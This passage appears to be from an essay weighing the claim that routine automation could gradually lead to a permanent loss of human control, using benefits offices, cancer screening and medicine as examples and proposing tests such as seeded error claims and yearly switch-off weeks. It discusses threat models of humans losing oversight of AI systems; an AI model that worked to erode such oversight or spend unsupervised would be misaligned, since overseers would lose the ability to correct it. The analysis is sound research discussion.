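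The competition step also looks weaker for routine decisions than for business in general. Many clinical psychologists and lawyers, for example, have been slow to adopt tools that would help them. A benefits office has no rival that could put it out of business, but it may hire contractors. If a human check adds £3 to a decision that otherwise costs £7, a contractor who keeps the check has to charge 43 per cent more than one who drops it. The government can remove that disadvantage by requiring every bidder to include the check. No authority can impose such a rule on rival countries, so competition is a more serious problem for armies than for benefits offices.

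Governments also serve people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it grew rich on oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that both examples come from societies that still depend on workers, and that depended on them even more when their institutions took shape. Nobody has seen a modern state that doesn't need its people's labour, so both sides must argue by analogy.

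An organisation can lose the skill to do a system's work and still keep control of the system, if it can judge the results. Few people can work out a square root by hand, but engineers would notice if their calculators were wrong, because the things they built would stop fitting together. A cancer screening programme can count the cancers that turn up later in people it cleared. Benefit decisions are harder to judge this way, because an honest claimant who gives up after a refusal leaves no sign that it was wrong. Somebody has to investigate a sample of refusals, which takes the same skill as deciding claims, and the office may have stopped paying for that skill.

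There is evidence for single steps, but not for the whole route from routine automation to a permanent loss of control. Organisations automate for good reasons, some pursue bad targets, and doctors may lose some of their sharpness while software helps them. Researchers have argued that such steps could lead to a permanent loss of control, but they haven't observed this happening.

### What would make the claim stronger or weaker?

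Some steps in the route are easy to test. Each year, benefits offices could add 100 claims with known errors to their approval queues and count how many the clerks catch. If clerks caught fewer each year in offices that use AI, but not in similar offices that don't, that would be direct evidence for the second step. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. This would make a change in the patients, like the one in Poland, much less likely to distort the result.

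An office could also measure how hard it would be to go back by switching its system off for one week a year and recording how many claims the staff decide and how many they get right. If the results get worse every year, the fifth step is under way. Governments could also publish how long each system kept running after somebody first proved a serious fault. Shorter delays would be evidence against the gradual route, and longer ones would support it, especially if managers said they had kept a faulty system because they had no other way to do the work.

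For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. They would also track how complex laws become, as a rough guide to whether people can still follow them. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. A large fall wouldn't prove that people in general had lost influence, because the money might go to company owners. After such a fall, the claim of lost influence would look much stronger if governments also paid less attention to voters as they came to rely less on taxes from wages, and much weaker if elections went on changing policy as much as before.
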